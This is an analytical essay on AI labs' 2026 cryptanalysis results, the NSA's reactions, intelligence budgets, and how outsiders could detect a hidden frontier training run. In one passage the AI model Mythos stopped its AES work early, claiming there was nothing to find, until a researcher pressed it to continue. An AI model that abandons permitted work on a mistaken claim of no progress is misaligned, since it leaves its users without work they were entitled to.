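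The smallest version, HAWK-256, had seemed to need 2⁶⁴ steps to break, and the attack cut this to 2³⁸. A computer doing a billion steps a second would need 585 years for the first and less than five minutes for the second. The Hacker News (2026) gave Anthropic's estimates for the two larger versions, which fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ and from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸². Breaking either version remains far out of reach. Anthropic described the attack as halving HAWK's key strength, although the exponents for the three versions fell by only 28% to 41%. Anthropic estimated that restoring the security would have required doubling the key size, which would have removed much of HAWK's appeal. HAWK's designers had known about the attack since June. They withdrew the scheme within about 17 hours of Anthropic publishing the attack on 28 July, according to the newsletter qtonicquantum.

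A second result concerned AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. AES-128 has ten rounds, and Mythos made the best known attack on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster. The attack is not a practical threat because it still needs 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker. In early runs, the model stopped and reported that there was nothing to find in such a well-studied cipher, and the researcher had to send several short messages urging it to continue. Mythos then produced the attack in about a week, and two researchers needed nearly a month to verify it.

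An intelligence agency would have an advantage in checking such results. Anthropic's researchers spent several hundred hours learning enough cryptography to check theirs, while the NSA employs people who already know it. The NSA reportedly had Mythos Preview by April, so it could have run the same searches and picked out the good results much sooner, but nobody outside the agency knows whether it did.

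### The lattice papers of November 2026

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with results from an unreleased Claude model. The main paper is about the mathematical problems behind ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures. NIST standardised both in 2024 to replace methods, such as RSA, that a large quantum computer could break.

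The underlying problem is called learning with errors. Suppose the secret is the pair of numbers 3 and 5, and only remainders after dividing by 17 are kept. Someone multiplies the secret numbers by 2 and 7 and adds the results to get 41, which leaves a remainder of 7, then adds a small error of 1 and publishes 2, 7 and the answer 8. Without the errors, an attacker could find the secret from two such equations with school algebra. With errors and hundreds of unknowns, nobody knows a practical way to find it. The possible error-free answers form a lattice, and the attacker has to find the lattice point nearest to the published answers.

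ML-KEM and ML-DSA use structured lattices. They choose 256 numbers and rearrange them in a fixed way to make the multipliers for 256 equations, rather than choosing new multipliers for each equation. Like the attack that made GCHQ drop Soliloquy, Anthropic's new algorithm needs a quantum computer and works only on structured lattices.

Anthropic called the algorithm "asymptotically faster" than earlier methods. This means it is faster once the problem is large enough, but the phrase doesn't specify how large. The number of steps in earlier attacks grows exponentially with the size of the problem. The new algorithm takes quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any fixed power of the size but much more slowly than an exponential. The formulas in this table are invented, but they grow in the same way.

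| Size n | Exponential method, 2^(n/2) steps | Quasi-polynomial method, 2^((log₂ n)³) steps |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2¹²⁸ | 2⁵¹² |
| 2,048 | 2¹⁰²⁴ | 2¹³³¹ |
| 4,096 | 2²⁰⁴⁸ | 2¹⁷²⁸ |
| 16,384 | 2⁸¹⁹² | 2²⁷⁴⁴ |

The second method is far slower than the first at size 256 and far faster at size 16,384. It becomes faster only at sizes where neither method is close to feasible.

The real standards are on the side of the crossover that is unfavorable to an attacker. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry, assessed the main paper and called the amount of computation the attack needs "galactic". According to IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (2026), the group said that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would not come close to breaking ML-KEM-512 or ML-DSA-44, the smallest versions. The group also warned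 against enlarging the schemes' blocks of 256, because quantum security would then grow much more slowly than people had believed. The standards get their extra strength by using more blocks of the same size.

NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reported that the attack needs at least "21000" qubits, evidently a misprint of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ that lost the superscript. The article also said that such a machine would require more atoms than the observable universe contains, which is not true of 21,000 qubits. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, gave the group's minimum as a 302-digit number, and 2¹⁰⁰⁰ has 302 digits.

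NPR also seems to have mistaken operations for qubits. One qubit can take part in many operations, so the group's figure does not determine how big the machine would have to be. The figure still rules out the attack, because a quantum computer that had done a billion billion operations a second since the Big Bang would have completed only about 2¹¹⁸.

CIRG expects people to improve the attack soon, but does not know whether the improvements will ever extend to the real standards. Outsiders reduced the work needed to attack SHA-0 from 2⁶¹ to 2⁵¹ in six years, but an attack that starts above 2¹⁰⁰⁰ would need several new ideas of that importance or a single much bigger one. Anthropic said its long-term confidence in structured lattices had fallen, which seems about right. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, was more worried because AI is producing mathematics so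 quickly. "I think we are in a period of enormous volatility for cryptography," he told NPR. IT-Administrator also mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that need only ordinary computers and take slightly less than exponential time. These attacks build on a mathematical result from OpenAI.

### Checked proofs and the other three papers

Anthropic also published the main claims in Lean 4, according to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*. Lean is a language for writing proofs in such detail that a computer can check every step. This is valuable because the machine needed to test the algorithm doesn't exist, and because claims about lattices can be refuted quickly. In July 2026 Daniel Simon, a pioneer of quantum computing, circulated a draft that would have damaged lattice cryptography much more. About two weeks later three researchers proved that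 his argument could not work, according to Keyfactor, a company that manages digital certificates. A proof that has passed Lean is very unlikely to fail in that way, but people still have to check that the definitions in the Lean files match the problems that cryptographers care about.

The other three papers strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, whose keys are larger and slower to use. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* says the papers show how solving one lattice problem can help to solve another, and refine estimates of how well existing techniques work. Such links can be reassuring, because a cipher is probably hard to break if anyone who broke it could also solve a problem that has defeated mathematicians for decades.

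Anthropic also reported that it had found no better attack of any kind on the main unstructured schemes. CIRG took this as "meaningful evidence" that the schemes are secure. The strength of such evidence depends on how hard somebody searched, and CIRG asked the laboratories to publish what they had tried and how much effort they had spent on each system. The agencies have presumably run many failed searches too, which would be just as useful to outsiders if they could see them.

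### Two weeks of drafts and rumours

Anthropic gave drafts to several cryptographers and the US government on 16 November. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, by thezvi, describes how the news got out. On 25 November, Aaronson wrote that the laboratories were almost certainly holding back important discoveries in cryptography. Four days later, Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who said he had been briefed on the main paper, posted a hash of its title. By the next morning, someone had worked out the title from the hash.

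CIRG became public the same weekend. Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, posted a link to its website without explanation, and many people concluded that someone had broken the encryption used by banks. He then said that the group was independent of Anthropic and that he had not been announcing anything, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). Several CIRG members had seen the drafts two weeks earlier, so the group's assessment was not rushed. Anthropic had chosen who saw the drafts, but the papers are now public. Cloudflare, which carries much of the internet's traffic, agreed the next day that the attack would need hardware far beyond anything that exists.

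The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reported that Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had obtained a draft, asked why it had been left to people like him to reassure the public. His complaint is fair. The episode is also relevant to secrecy, because the outline of a secret leaked within two weeks of reaching a few outside experts. But those experts expected publication shortly and had less reason to be careful than GCHQ's staff, who risked prosecution.

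### The warnings of 2 December

Two days after the papers appeared, the American government issued two statements. In the first, the NSA said that AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security" of some cryptographic systems in current use. It called this a "significant threat", told operators of national security systems to move to newer encryption faster, and said they should isolate and monitor any system they could not fix immediately. In the second, the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office jointly said that recent advances did not present an "immediate and widespread threat". Neither statement named the discoveries or the algorithms they affect.

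The two are compatible, because a threat can be serious without being both immediate and widespread. An attack might work against only a few systems, cost so much that only a state could afford it, or need another year of work. The NSA was also thinking of secrets that must be kept for decades, and warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later.

On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement, published by OpenAI, that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the encryption that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models "in recent months". They had reported the weaknesses to the government, which was referring to them on 2 December. Many people had assumed that the NSA meant the lattice papers, but a US official said that it did not, the Hindustan Times reported. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief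 executive, also said that his company's briefing was on a separate matter, according to IBTimes UK's *'Yes, It's a Big Deal'*. The weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies are withholding the methods and the exact dates of discovery.

Outsiders have looked for clues about the older systems in how companies behaved next. Google said in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities, the bodies that vouch for websites, if their keys use P-256, a standard elliptic curve. A little over half of the certificates issued in November contained a P-256 key, according to CNA's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning*. Mozilla is abandoning the curve too, but said it had no inside information. Prince advised people to treat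 everything that relies on RSA or elliptic curves as affected. P-256 is a reasonable guess, though nobody with direct knowledge has confirmed it. Kobeissi saw no sign that the browser makers believed anyone could break P-256 in practice today.

### Whether the NSA already knew

The NSA may have known of the weaknesses before the companies found them. It removed P-256 from its recommendations in 2015, and an unexplained change to a standard has been a sign of secret knowledge before, as with SHA-0. But the agency kept recommending P-384, a larger curve of the same kind, which would be odd if it had a powerful attack on elliptic curves in general. Dropping only P-256 would make sense if the agency simply wanted longer keys, or if its attack worked only on the smaller curve.

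The warning is poor evidence that the discoveries surprised the NSA, which would probably have issued much the same warning even if it had been using one of these weaknesses for ten years. Once two companies had separately found weaknesses within a few months, the agency would have had to assume that China could too. Its secret would have been losing value while the danger to America's own messages grew.

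The urgency is slightly better evidence of surprise. An agency with ten years' notice could have moved its most sensitive systems early and quietly, and would have had less need to tell their operators to hurry now. But those operators may not have been allowed to know about an attack, and an early move might have tipped off an opponent. The National Cyber Security Centre, GCHQ's protective arm, reacted more calmly. It asked organisations to finish their most important changes by the start of 2031, as IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Ignore This'* (2026) reported. This was already the British target. GCHQ may have been less alarmed, may have known less, or may have thought a faster timetable was unrealistic.

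A third possibility is that the NSA has stronger attacks that no company has found. It probably has no practical attack on ML-KEM or ML-DSA, because it tells operators of classified US systems to use them. If it could break them, the security of those systems would depend on nobody else finding the same attack, which developments in 2026 have made unsafe to assume. This reasoning does not apply to ciphers that only other countries use.

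A dated NSA paper describing one of the weaknesses, whether declassified or leaked, would show that the agency knew of it. So would records showing that the affected algorithm was removed from secret systems years ago for no stated reason. Once the companies publish their methods, outsiders can examine old NSA designs for defences against those methods, as Biham and Shamir did with the S-boxes of DES. Internal NSA messages from the week the companies made their reports would be the best evidence that the agency was surprised. If the NSA knows of more weaknesses, it might warn its own side against using an algorithm that nobody has publicly attacked.

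Hours before the lattice papers came out, two members of Congress asked for a classified briefing with the laboratories and several agencies. They could not disclose any answer they might get. The companies are also withholding the dates of their discoveries, so outsiders could not yet work out a lead time even if the NSA released its own papers.

### Reasons to publish in 1973 and in 2026

When Clifford Cocks found a public-key scheme in 1973, nobody at GCHQ stood to gain from publishing it. The agency had no customers or investors, and its mathematicians could not build a reputation outside it. As far as they knew, they also had no rivals. An AI company, by contrast, has several reasons to publish a new attack. Publishing advertises the model that found the attack, helps the company attract researchers, and supports its claim that it tests its products responsibly. Anthropic published its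 July and November results in full, with proofs or working code.

It could publish these results safely, though, because no product used HAWK, the attack on AES applied only to a weakened version, and the lattice algorithm is useless at real sizes. When the two companies found weaknesses in encryption that people use, they kept the methods to themselves, as an intelligence agency would have done. According to Infobae's *CEO de Cloudflare advierte que la inteligencia artificial, y no la computación* (2026), Prince had predicted in an interview on 1 December, a day before the government's warning, that such results would be too sensitive to publish immediately. The published papers therefore understate what the laboratories can do.

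The comparison with 1973 is also imperfect because Cocks had found a way to protect messages, while the AI laboratories found ways to attack them. Publishing his scheme would have endangered nobody's messages. A closer parallel is differential cryptanalysis, which worked against many other ciphers, so IBM kept it secret after talking to the NSA. OpenAI and Anthropic say they too consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. The government thus has at least one unpublished idea in cryptanalysis that it got from companies.

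IBM and the NSA said nothing about their attack for about sixteen years. This time the public learned within months that weaknesses existed, partly because people can switch to the post-quantum standards without knowing what is wrong with the old ones. Even a vague warning can do harm, since Infobae reported that bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves to prove who owns a coin, fell by as much as 14% the next day. Neither company can count on keeping the details secret for long, because each knows that the other found weaknesses independently. GCHQ had no such evidence of a rival discovery in 1973, three years before Diffie and Hellman published.

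## What budgets and staffing reveal

An agency can find a new attack on a cipher for the price of a few mathematicians' salaries, but training a better general model than any laboratory has would strain even a large agency's budget. Budget figures are therefore mainly useful for judging claims that an agency has secretly trained such a model. The American government publishes only two intelligence budget totals a year, so outsiders have to estimate the NSA's share.

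### The published totals

The National Intelligence Program funds intelligence that serves the whole government, including all of the CIA's work and the NSA's strategic work. The Military Intelligence Program funds intelligence that supports military operations, including some of the NSA's work. ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations* and *DOW Discloses $31B FY26 Military Intelligence Program Budget* give the latest totals. Fiscal 2026 ran from October 2025 through September 2026.

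| Fiscal year | National Intelligence Program | Military Intelligence Program |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $71.7 billion | $27.9 billion |
| 2024 | $76.5 billion | $29.8 billion |
| 2025 | $73.3 billion | $27.8 billion |
| 2026 | $78.1 billion | $30.9 billion |
| 2027 (request) | $81.9 billion | $50.0 billion |

Together the two programmes received $109 billion in fiscal 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Spending Trends* (2024) lists spending that this total leaves out, including intelligence offices that some departments fund themselves. The Pentagon also leaves out AWACS radar planes and Reaper drones, because gathering intelligence is not their main purpose. But the national programme pays for compartmented work throughout the agencies, so if the NSA paid for a secret model from that programme, the published total includes that money.

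The military request for 2027 is $19 billion, or 62%, above what Congress provided for 2026, and the Pentagon explained the increase only by referring to the secretary's "strategic priorities". The extra money could be for a hidden AI programme, but it could as easily be for satellites, and money requested for 2027 cannot have paid for a model that already exists.

### From the 2013 leak to an estimate for the NSA

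Outsiders last saw a breakdown by agency in August 2013, when the Washington Post published parts of the budget request that Snowden had leaked. The request was for $52.6 billion, of which the NSA's part was $10.8 billion, or 20.5%. If the NSA still gets the same share of the national programme, its budget for fiscal 2026 was

0.205 × $78.1 billion = $16.0 billion

Each part of this calculation can be wrong. The 2013 figures are what the agencies requested, and automatic spending cuts later reduced that year's national total to about $49 billion. The NSA's line also covered military personnel; *Wired* reported that it supported some 35,000 people across the agency and the armed forces. The share is thirteen years old, and agencies' shares change. West Hawaii Today's *Washington’s $52.6B ‘Black Budget’ exposed* (2013), a reprint of the Post's article, says that the CIA's spending had surged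 past every other agency's. Nobody outside government knows how much the NSA gets from the military programme.

| Assumption | NSA budget, fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|
| 15% of the national programme, nothing from the military one | $11.7 billion |
| 20.5% of the national programme, nothing from the military one | $16.0 billion |
| 25% of the national programme, 10% of the military one | $22.6 billion |

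The shares in the top and bottom rows are guesses. The leak gives some idea of how accurate such guesses are. Shortly before it, CNN Money had put the NSA's budget at about $10 billion, which was only 7% too low, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Agency Budgets Revealed in Washington Post* (2013). The CIA's request, $14.7 billion, was far above outside estimates. Before the leak, outsiders had no way to tell which of these estimates was accurate.

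### Comparing the NSA with the technology companies

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a *Financial Times* count made after their first-quarter results. In July Amazon raised its plan to about $220 billion and Alphabet raised its plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion, so the final total should be higher. The $725 billion is 32 times the highest estimate for the NSA, 45 times the middle estimate and 62 times the lowest.

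The same four companies' annual reports show roughly $16 billion in capital spending in 2013, about one and a half times the NSA's budget. The national intelligence programme has grown by 48% since then, and most of that is inflation. The NSA was once among the most important customers for supercomputers, but it can no longer expect to outspend industry on computing.

The ratio of 45 is nevertheless a poor measure of who is ahead in AI. It compares a whole agency's budget with the companies' spending on buildings and equipment, and most of the agency's money goes to other things. Nearly half of the 2013 request for all the agencies, $25.3 billion, was for collecting data, and more than $14 billion was for management, facilities and support, according to Pew Research Center. Dark Reading reports that the NSA requested $1.59 billion for general computer systems, about 15% of its budget. The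 same share today would be $2.4 billion, which would also have to cover email and storage, so by this measure the gap in computing is much wider than 45 to 1.

The companies' figure is misleading in the opposite direction, because most of those data centres serve customers, who use them to search the web, watch videos and run their own businesses' software. The research institute Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and training. OpenAI must be spending several times as much now, but even the 2024 sum is almost a third of the middle estimate for the NSA. The agency could perhaps have found $5 billion for one year. To keep up with a laboratory year after year, it would have had to give up much of its other work or get much more money, and the members of Congress who see the secret breakdown would probably have noticed.

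The agencies run much of their classified AI on Amazon's cloud. When the NSA pays Amazon, the payment counts as intelligence spending, but it also helps to pay for data centres that count as Amazon's capital spending. Amazon has announced a plan to spend $50 billion on expanding its services for the government, according to Cybersecurity Italia's *Intelligence Usa, 9 miliardi di dollari a NSA e CIA*. Those data centres are in effect government capacity, but counting them as Amazon's spending makes the government look further behind the companies.

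An agency also doesn't have to pay what a model cost to develop. If a laboratory spends $5 billion on a model and charges the NSA $50 million a year to use it, the NSA has the same model as the laboratory for 1% of the development cost per year. So although the spending gap makes it unlikely that the NSA has trained a better general model, it is no evidence against the NSA having better access to one than other customers have.

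### The request for $9 billion of chips

A more recent budget request is better evidence than any ratio. Shortly before the June executive order, the New York Times reported that the White House had approved a classified request for $9 billion to buy advanced AI chips for the CIA, the NSA and other agencies. According to Key4biz's *Chip AI, la Casa Bianca prepara 9 miliardi per l'intelligence*, a lack of chips was limiting the agencies' ability to test or use the newest commercial models on their classified networks. The agencies particularly wanted Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which need liquid cooling and far more electricity than most secure data centres can supply. Congress still had to approve the money, and even then Amazon and other suppliers would need a long time to build suitable classified data centres. Meanwhile the administration was moving $800 million from other purposes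 to get computing power sooner.

Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one, so if the NSA had a hidden cluster large enough to train a frontier model, it could have run the commercial models on a small part of it. Officials who want $9 billion have a reason to exaggerate a shortage, and those who spoke to the newspaper were anonymous. The cluster might also belong to a compartment that does not share its chips. But $9 billion is more than half the NSA's estimated annual budget, and the White House would be unlikely to approve so much for chips that one of the main recipients already had. The report also gives an ordinary explanation for the shortage, that the agencies had not invested enough in data centres in earlier years.

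The agencies want the chips from this purchase to run other people's models, but they could later use the same chips to train one. If each chip costs $50,000 with its share of the building and cooling, an assumption made only for illustration, $9 billion would pay for 180,000 chips, five times as many as the hypothetical training run in the opening section needed.

Los Alamos, which also does secret work for the government, had a similar problem. Its director of AI for national security, Jason Pruet, told the laboratory's magazine that recent progress in AI made him feel "like we're behind". He said the companies were "so far ahead" that working with them was the only possible path (Dickman 2025, *Q&A with Jason Pruet*). The laboratory's Venado supercomputer has 2,500 GPUs, which would need almost four years to finish the hypothetical run if they were as fast as the chips in it. Pruet was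 arguing for more public investment, but the GPU count does not depend on his opinion. He would not necessarily know what the NSA has.

### The reported cost of testing models

In September 2026, the *Washington Sun* reported, citing two unnamed sources, that the NSA spends billions of dollars a year testing AI models. Nobody has publicly confirmed this, and it is hard to reconcile with other public information.

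If "billions" means at least $2 billion, testing would take at least an eighth of the NSA's estimated budget, and most of what the agency might spend on general computer systems. Mythos found its attack on HAWK for roughly $100,000 at customer prices. At that rate, $2 billion would pay for 20,000 such projects a year, or about 55 a day, and the NSA would have trouble finding enough people to read the results.

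The timing also makes an annual cost in the billions very unlikely, unless the NSA was already testing models on that scale before the June order. ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026) notes that, at the end of August, Kosiba did not say whether the testing programme set up by the order was running yet.

The sources may have been counting something broader. If "testing" includes new chips, secure data centres and the salaries of everyone who tries out a model, the total could reach billions, especially once the agencies begin to spend the $9 billion. The story may therefore be an inaccurate account of a real expense. Even if it is exactly right, it doesn't suggest that the NSA has a better model of its own, because spending that much to examine other people's models would show that the agency takes them seriously.

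### Pricing a code-breaking machine

Outsiders have drawn one good inference about the NSA from costs. It comes from *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, a 2015 paper by David Adrian and thirteen colleagues that is better known as Logjam, after an attack it describes. The paper suggests that the agency's success in reading VPN traffic came from exploiting the public numbers that many VPNs share.

The researchers first did the calculation themselves for a 512-bit prime, an already obsolete size that some servers still accepted. The one-time preparation took about a week on a few thousand processor cores. After that, they could recover the key to an individual connection in about a minute.

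They then estimated that for 1,024-bit primes, the size most VPNs used, the preparation would take about 45 million years on a single core, and breaking each connection after that would take about 30 days. An agency with 10,000 cores could break a connection in under five minutes. Doing the preparation on ordinary computers would be expensive, but the researchers estimated that a machine with specially designed chips, costing a few hundred million dollars, could do it for one prime a year.

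The leaked budget shows that the NSA could have afforded this. A $300 million machine would have taken less than 3% of the $10.8 billion that the agency requested for 2013, and the request already included about $1 billion for breaking into computer networks. Breaking one prime would have opened connections to about two-thirds of VPN servers and a quarter of the servers that administrators use to control computers remotely. Breaking a second would have opened connections to 18% of the million most popular secure websites. These are shares of servers rather than of traffic, so the share of traffic that the NSA could read might have been much smaller.

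With $10.8 billion, the NSA could have afforded the machine, and it would have wanted it, but this doesn't show that the agency built one. The leaked descriptions of the NSA's VPN system make the argument much stronger. The system needed both sides of the opening exchange between the two computers, which it passed to high-performance computers that returned the key, as the attack would require. If the NSA had stolen the keys from routers instead, it would have had less need for the supercomputers. The researchers said they could not prove their explanation, but they thought it fitted the documents better than any other.

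The cost estimate did not have to be very accurate either, because the NSA could still have paid for the machine over a few years if it had cost three times as much. The argument works because the task is specific and its cost can be calculated, and because documents written for another purpose describe the equipment it requires.

Nobody has made an equally good argument that an agency has trained a secret frontier model. Outsiders can roughly estimate the cost of training, and an agency could probably afford a single run. But no leaked document describes the equipment or the staff, and the report about chips suggests that the equipment was missing.

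### Mathematicians, AI researchers and their pay

People often call the NSA the largest employer of mathematicians in the United States, but the agency doesn't publish how many it employs. MIT Technology Review counted 500 to 1,000 people in the NSA's research directorate, including engineers and computer scientists. They are a small part of the workforce, and paying each of them $200,000 a year would cost at most $200 million, a little over 1% of the agency's estimated budget. The NSA can easily afford a large group to look for unpublished ideas, whatever the technology companies spend.

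The leaked request also shows how little the agency was spending on a subject that later became one of the most important. The Intercept's *Black Budget* reproduces a page on research into human language technology, the software that helps analysts search and understand intercepted speech and text. The agency requested $29.4 million for the project for 2013, down 14% from the year before, and the project had eight civilian posts. Eight people would not need that much, so most of the money presumably went to contractors and universities. Other parts of the budget may have paid for language research too. Still, the proposed cut suggests that managers did not foresee what language models would become.

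A secret programme to build frontier models would need people with recent experience of building such models, and nearly all of them work for companies. The law caps most federal salaries at a little under $200,000. The *Wall Street Journal* reported at the end of 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that Meta offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though he had a reason to make Meta seem desperate to hire.

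Pay rules are a bigger obstacle than cost. Five hundred researchers at $1.5 million each would cost $750 million a year, less than 5% of the NSA's estimated budget. The agency could not pay its own employees that much, but it could hire a contractor that paid them more than it could. Some researchers would also accept less money out of patriotism or to work with data and problems they could not find elsewhere. Pure mathematicians would give up less, since many of them would otherwise work at universities.

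Israel got around the problem by calling up reservists from technology companies. The United States has tried something much smaller. In June 2025 the army made four technology executives, including OpenAI's chief product officer, Kevin Weil, part-time reserve officers to advise it. A secret laboratory would need at least dozens of experienced researchers to build a model, and their former colleagues would notice if that many left the field at once.

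The NSA has recently been losing staff. The Record reported in May 2025 that the agency planned to cut up to 2,000 civilian posts. That August Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, revoked the security clearances of 37 current and former officials, including Vinh Nguyen, a senior AI specialist at the NSA. The revocations are weak evidence that the NSA was not in the middle of its most ambitious AI project. It would be strange to revoke a senior AI specialist's clearance during such a project, but the revocations were political, and whoever drew up the list may not have considered what Nguyen was working on.

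Departures could also shorten the agency's lead in ideas. A mathematician who leaves the NSA for an AI company must still keep the agency's secrets, but will remember which problems turned out to have solutions. A researcher had to keep urging Mythos to continue after it responded that there was nothing to find in AES. Someone who already knew that an attack on some other cipher existed would have a much better reason to persist, and could do so without explaining why.

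## Whether a secret training run could be hidden

An agency with the money and researchers for a frontier model would still have to house, power and cool the chips. A United Nations (2025) brief on verifying AI agreements argues that these physical requirements make computing power easier to monitor than data or algorithms. How easily a secret project's computing power could be monitored depends on how large the project has to be.

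### The size of the project

The largest training run with a public estimate produced Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI puts it at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly four times the invented run in the opening section. Suppose an agency wanted to match it in 90 days with chips like Nvidia's H100, which can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, so assume they achieve 40% of that speed. Ninety days is about 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds, so the agency would need

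5 × 10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 160,000 chips

About 160,000 H100 chips would draw 225 megawatts (MW), at 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of 700,000 H100s and cost $35 billion, or $50,000 per H100 equivalent for the whole site. At that price, the agency would pay $8 billion, half the middle estimate of the NSA's annual budget.

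Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4 cost $490 million, or about $2 for each of the 246 million hours of chip time the run used. This is much less than the full price of the cluster because the chips can do other work for years afterwards. An agency that wanted its own secret cluster would have to pay the full price upfront.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The third row of the table uses Epoch AI's estimates of the chip time and electricity used to train Grok 4, which are lower than those in the example.

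| Assumption | Chips | Power | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 160,000 | 225 MW | $8.0 billion |
| Chips achieve 30% of their top speed | 214,000 | 300 MW | $10.7 billion |
| Epoch AI's estimates for Grok 4, over 90 days | 114,000 | 144 MW | $5.7 billion |
| The run takes a year | 40,000 | 55 MW | $2.0 billion |
| A secret method needs a fifth of the operations | 32,000 | 45 MW | $1.6 billion |
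| The run is five times larger | 800,000 | 1,125 MW | $40 billion |

A year-long run would be much easier to hide, but the agency would probably lose its lead while it waited. The training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Because of this growth, a secret equivalent of Grok 4 would not have put an agency ahead of the laboratories at the end of 2026. By then, the agency may have needed something closer to the last row of the table, unless it also had the secret method, which would bring the cost back down to $8 billion.

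The final run is also only part of the work, because developers first test ideas on smaller models and some large runs fail. Epoch AI therefore separates companies' spending on computing for research from the cost of their final runs. The experiments and failures can cost more than the final run. If they took three times as many operations as the final run, the agency would have to run its 160,000 chips for a year, or 40,000 chips for four years. It could avoid most of that computing by copying published methods, but then it would have little reason to expect a better model than the companies'.

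### Government and company computers

The NSA's best-known data centre, at Bluffdale in Utah, has a reported capacity of 65 MW, less than a third of what the example needs. The agency built it mainly to store and process intercepted data. The site could power the year-long run, but little else during that time.

The Energy Department has larger machines for this kind of work. El Capitan, the supercomputer that simulates nuclear weapons at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, has about 44,500 AI-capable chips and draws some 30 MW. If each chip were as fast as an H100, the machine would need almost eleven months for the example run, and the weapons scientists would be unable to use it during that time. In October 2025 the department announced a much bigger machine, Solstice, with 100,000 newer Nvidia chips, for Argonne National Laboratory. Solstice would be large enough, but it is publicly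 known and intended for scientists, so it would be an awkward place for a secret project.

The New Carlisle site could finish the same run in three weeks. It is no longer the largest site. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* ranked Colossus 2, Musk's data centre in Tennessee, as the largest in November 2026.

Governments used to have a much larger share of this capacity. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) catalogued about 500 machines and found that companies' share of the computing power rose from about 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share held by governments and universities fell. The catalogue covers only a minority of the world's machines and would not include a successfully hidden one, so the finding applies only to known machines. Still, it shows that a secret government cluster would now be an exception to a strong trend, whereas in 2019 it would have been less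 unusual.

Epoch AI estimated that a US national project on the scale of the Manhattan Project could gather the equivalent of 27 million H100s and train a model with about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 600 times as much as Grok 4. Such a project could not be kept secret, because it would take most of the country's AI chips.

### What outsiders could notice

Chip sales are a good place to start looking for a hidden training run, because few companies can make the chips. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all the advanced ones, and only three firms make the fast memory that goes with them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's figures to estimate how many chips could be in unknown hands. Chips equivalent to 20.2 million H100s were sold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI could match 15.7 million of these to a company and another 1.1 million to China. The other 3.4 million belong to smaller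 companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could identify many of these too, leaving about a million, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

The example needs only 160,000 chips, so the sales figures cannot rule it out. The limit also applies only to hidden clusters made of chips with no known owner. An agency could instead use Amazon's chips, and Epoch AI would have counted them as Amazon's.

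Electricity use is harder to disguise. Most commercial buildings use less power at night, while a cluster in the middle of a training run draws nearly the same amount around the clock. The local power company would know about a steady 225 MW load, but it might not know what the power was for, because smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines have similar demand. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some drawing up to 500 MW.

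Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, and the cooling equipment has to stand outdoors. At 10 MW, enough for about 10,000 H100s, a data centre usually has rows of cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place beside a fairly small building. Satellites can photograph these, and infrared images can show the heat. A program that the researcher Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centres in satellite pictures found every one above 10 MW in its sample and none of the smaller ones. The sample was small, and Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their 10 MW threshold rests on this single analysis. But the example uses more than twenty times that much power, so even a large error in the threshold would make little difference.

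Recognising a data centre is much easier than finding out that it is secret. According to 404 Media, Epoch AI maps American sites from satellite pictures and permits, but warns that even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal who uses it. Its catalogue also covered only an estimated 26% of the world's AI computing capacity in March 2026, according to *Largest AI Data Center*, a repost of an Epoch AI article. The article adds that few unlisted sites are likely to be larger than those listed, because Epoch AI looked for the largest first. A 160,000-chip site is less than a quarter of the size of New Carlisle, so it could easily be missing from the catalogue.

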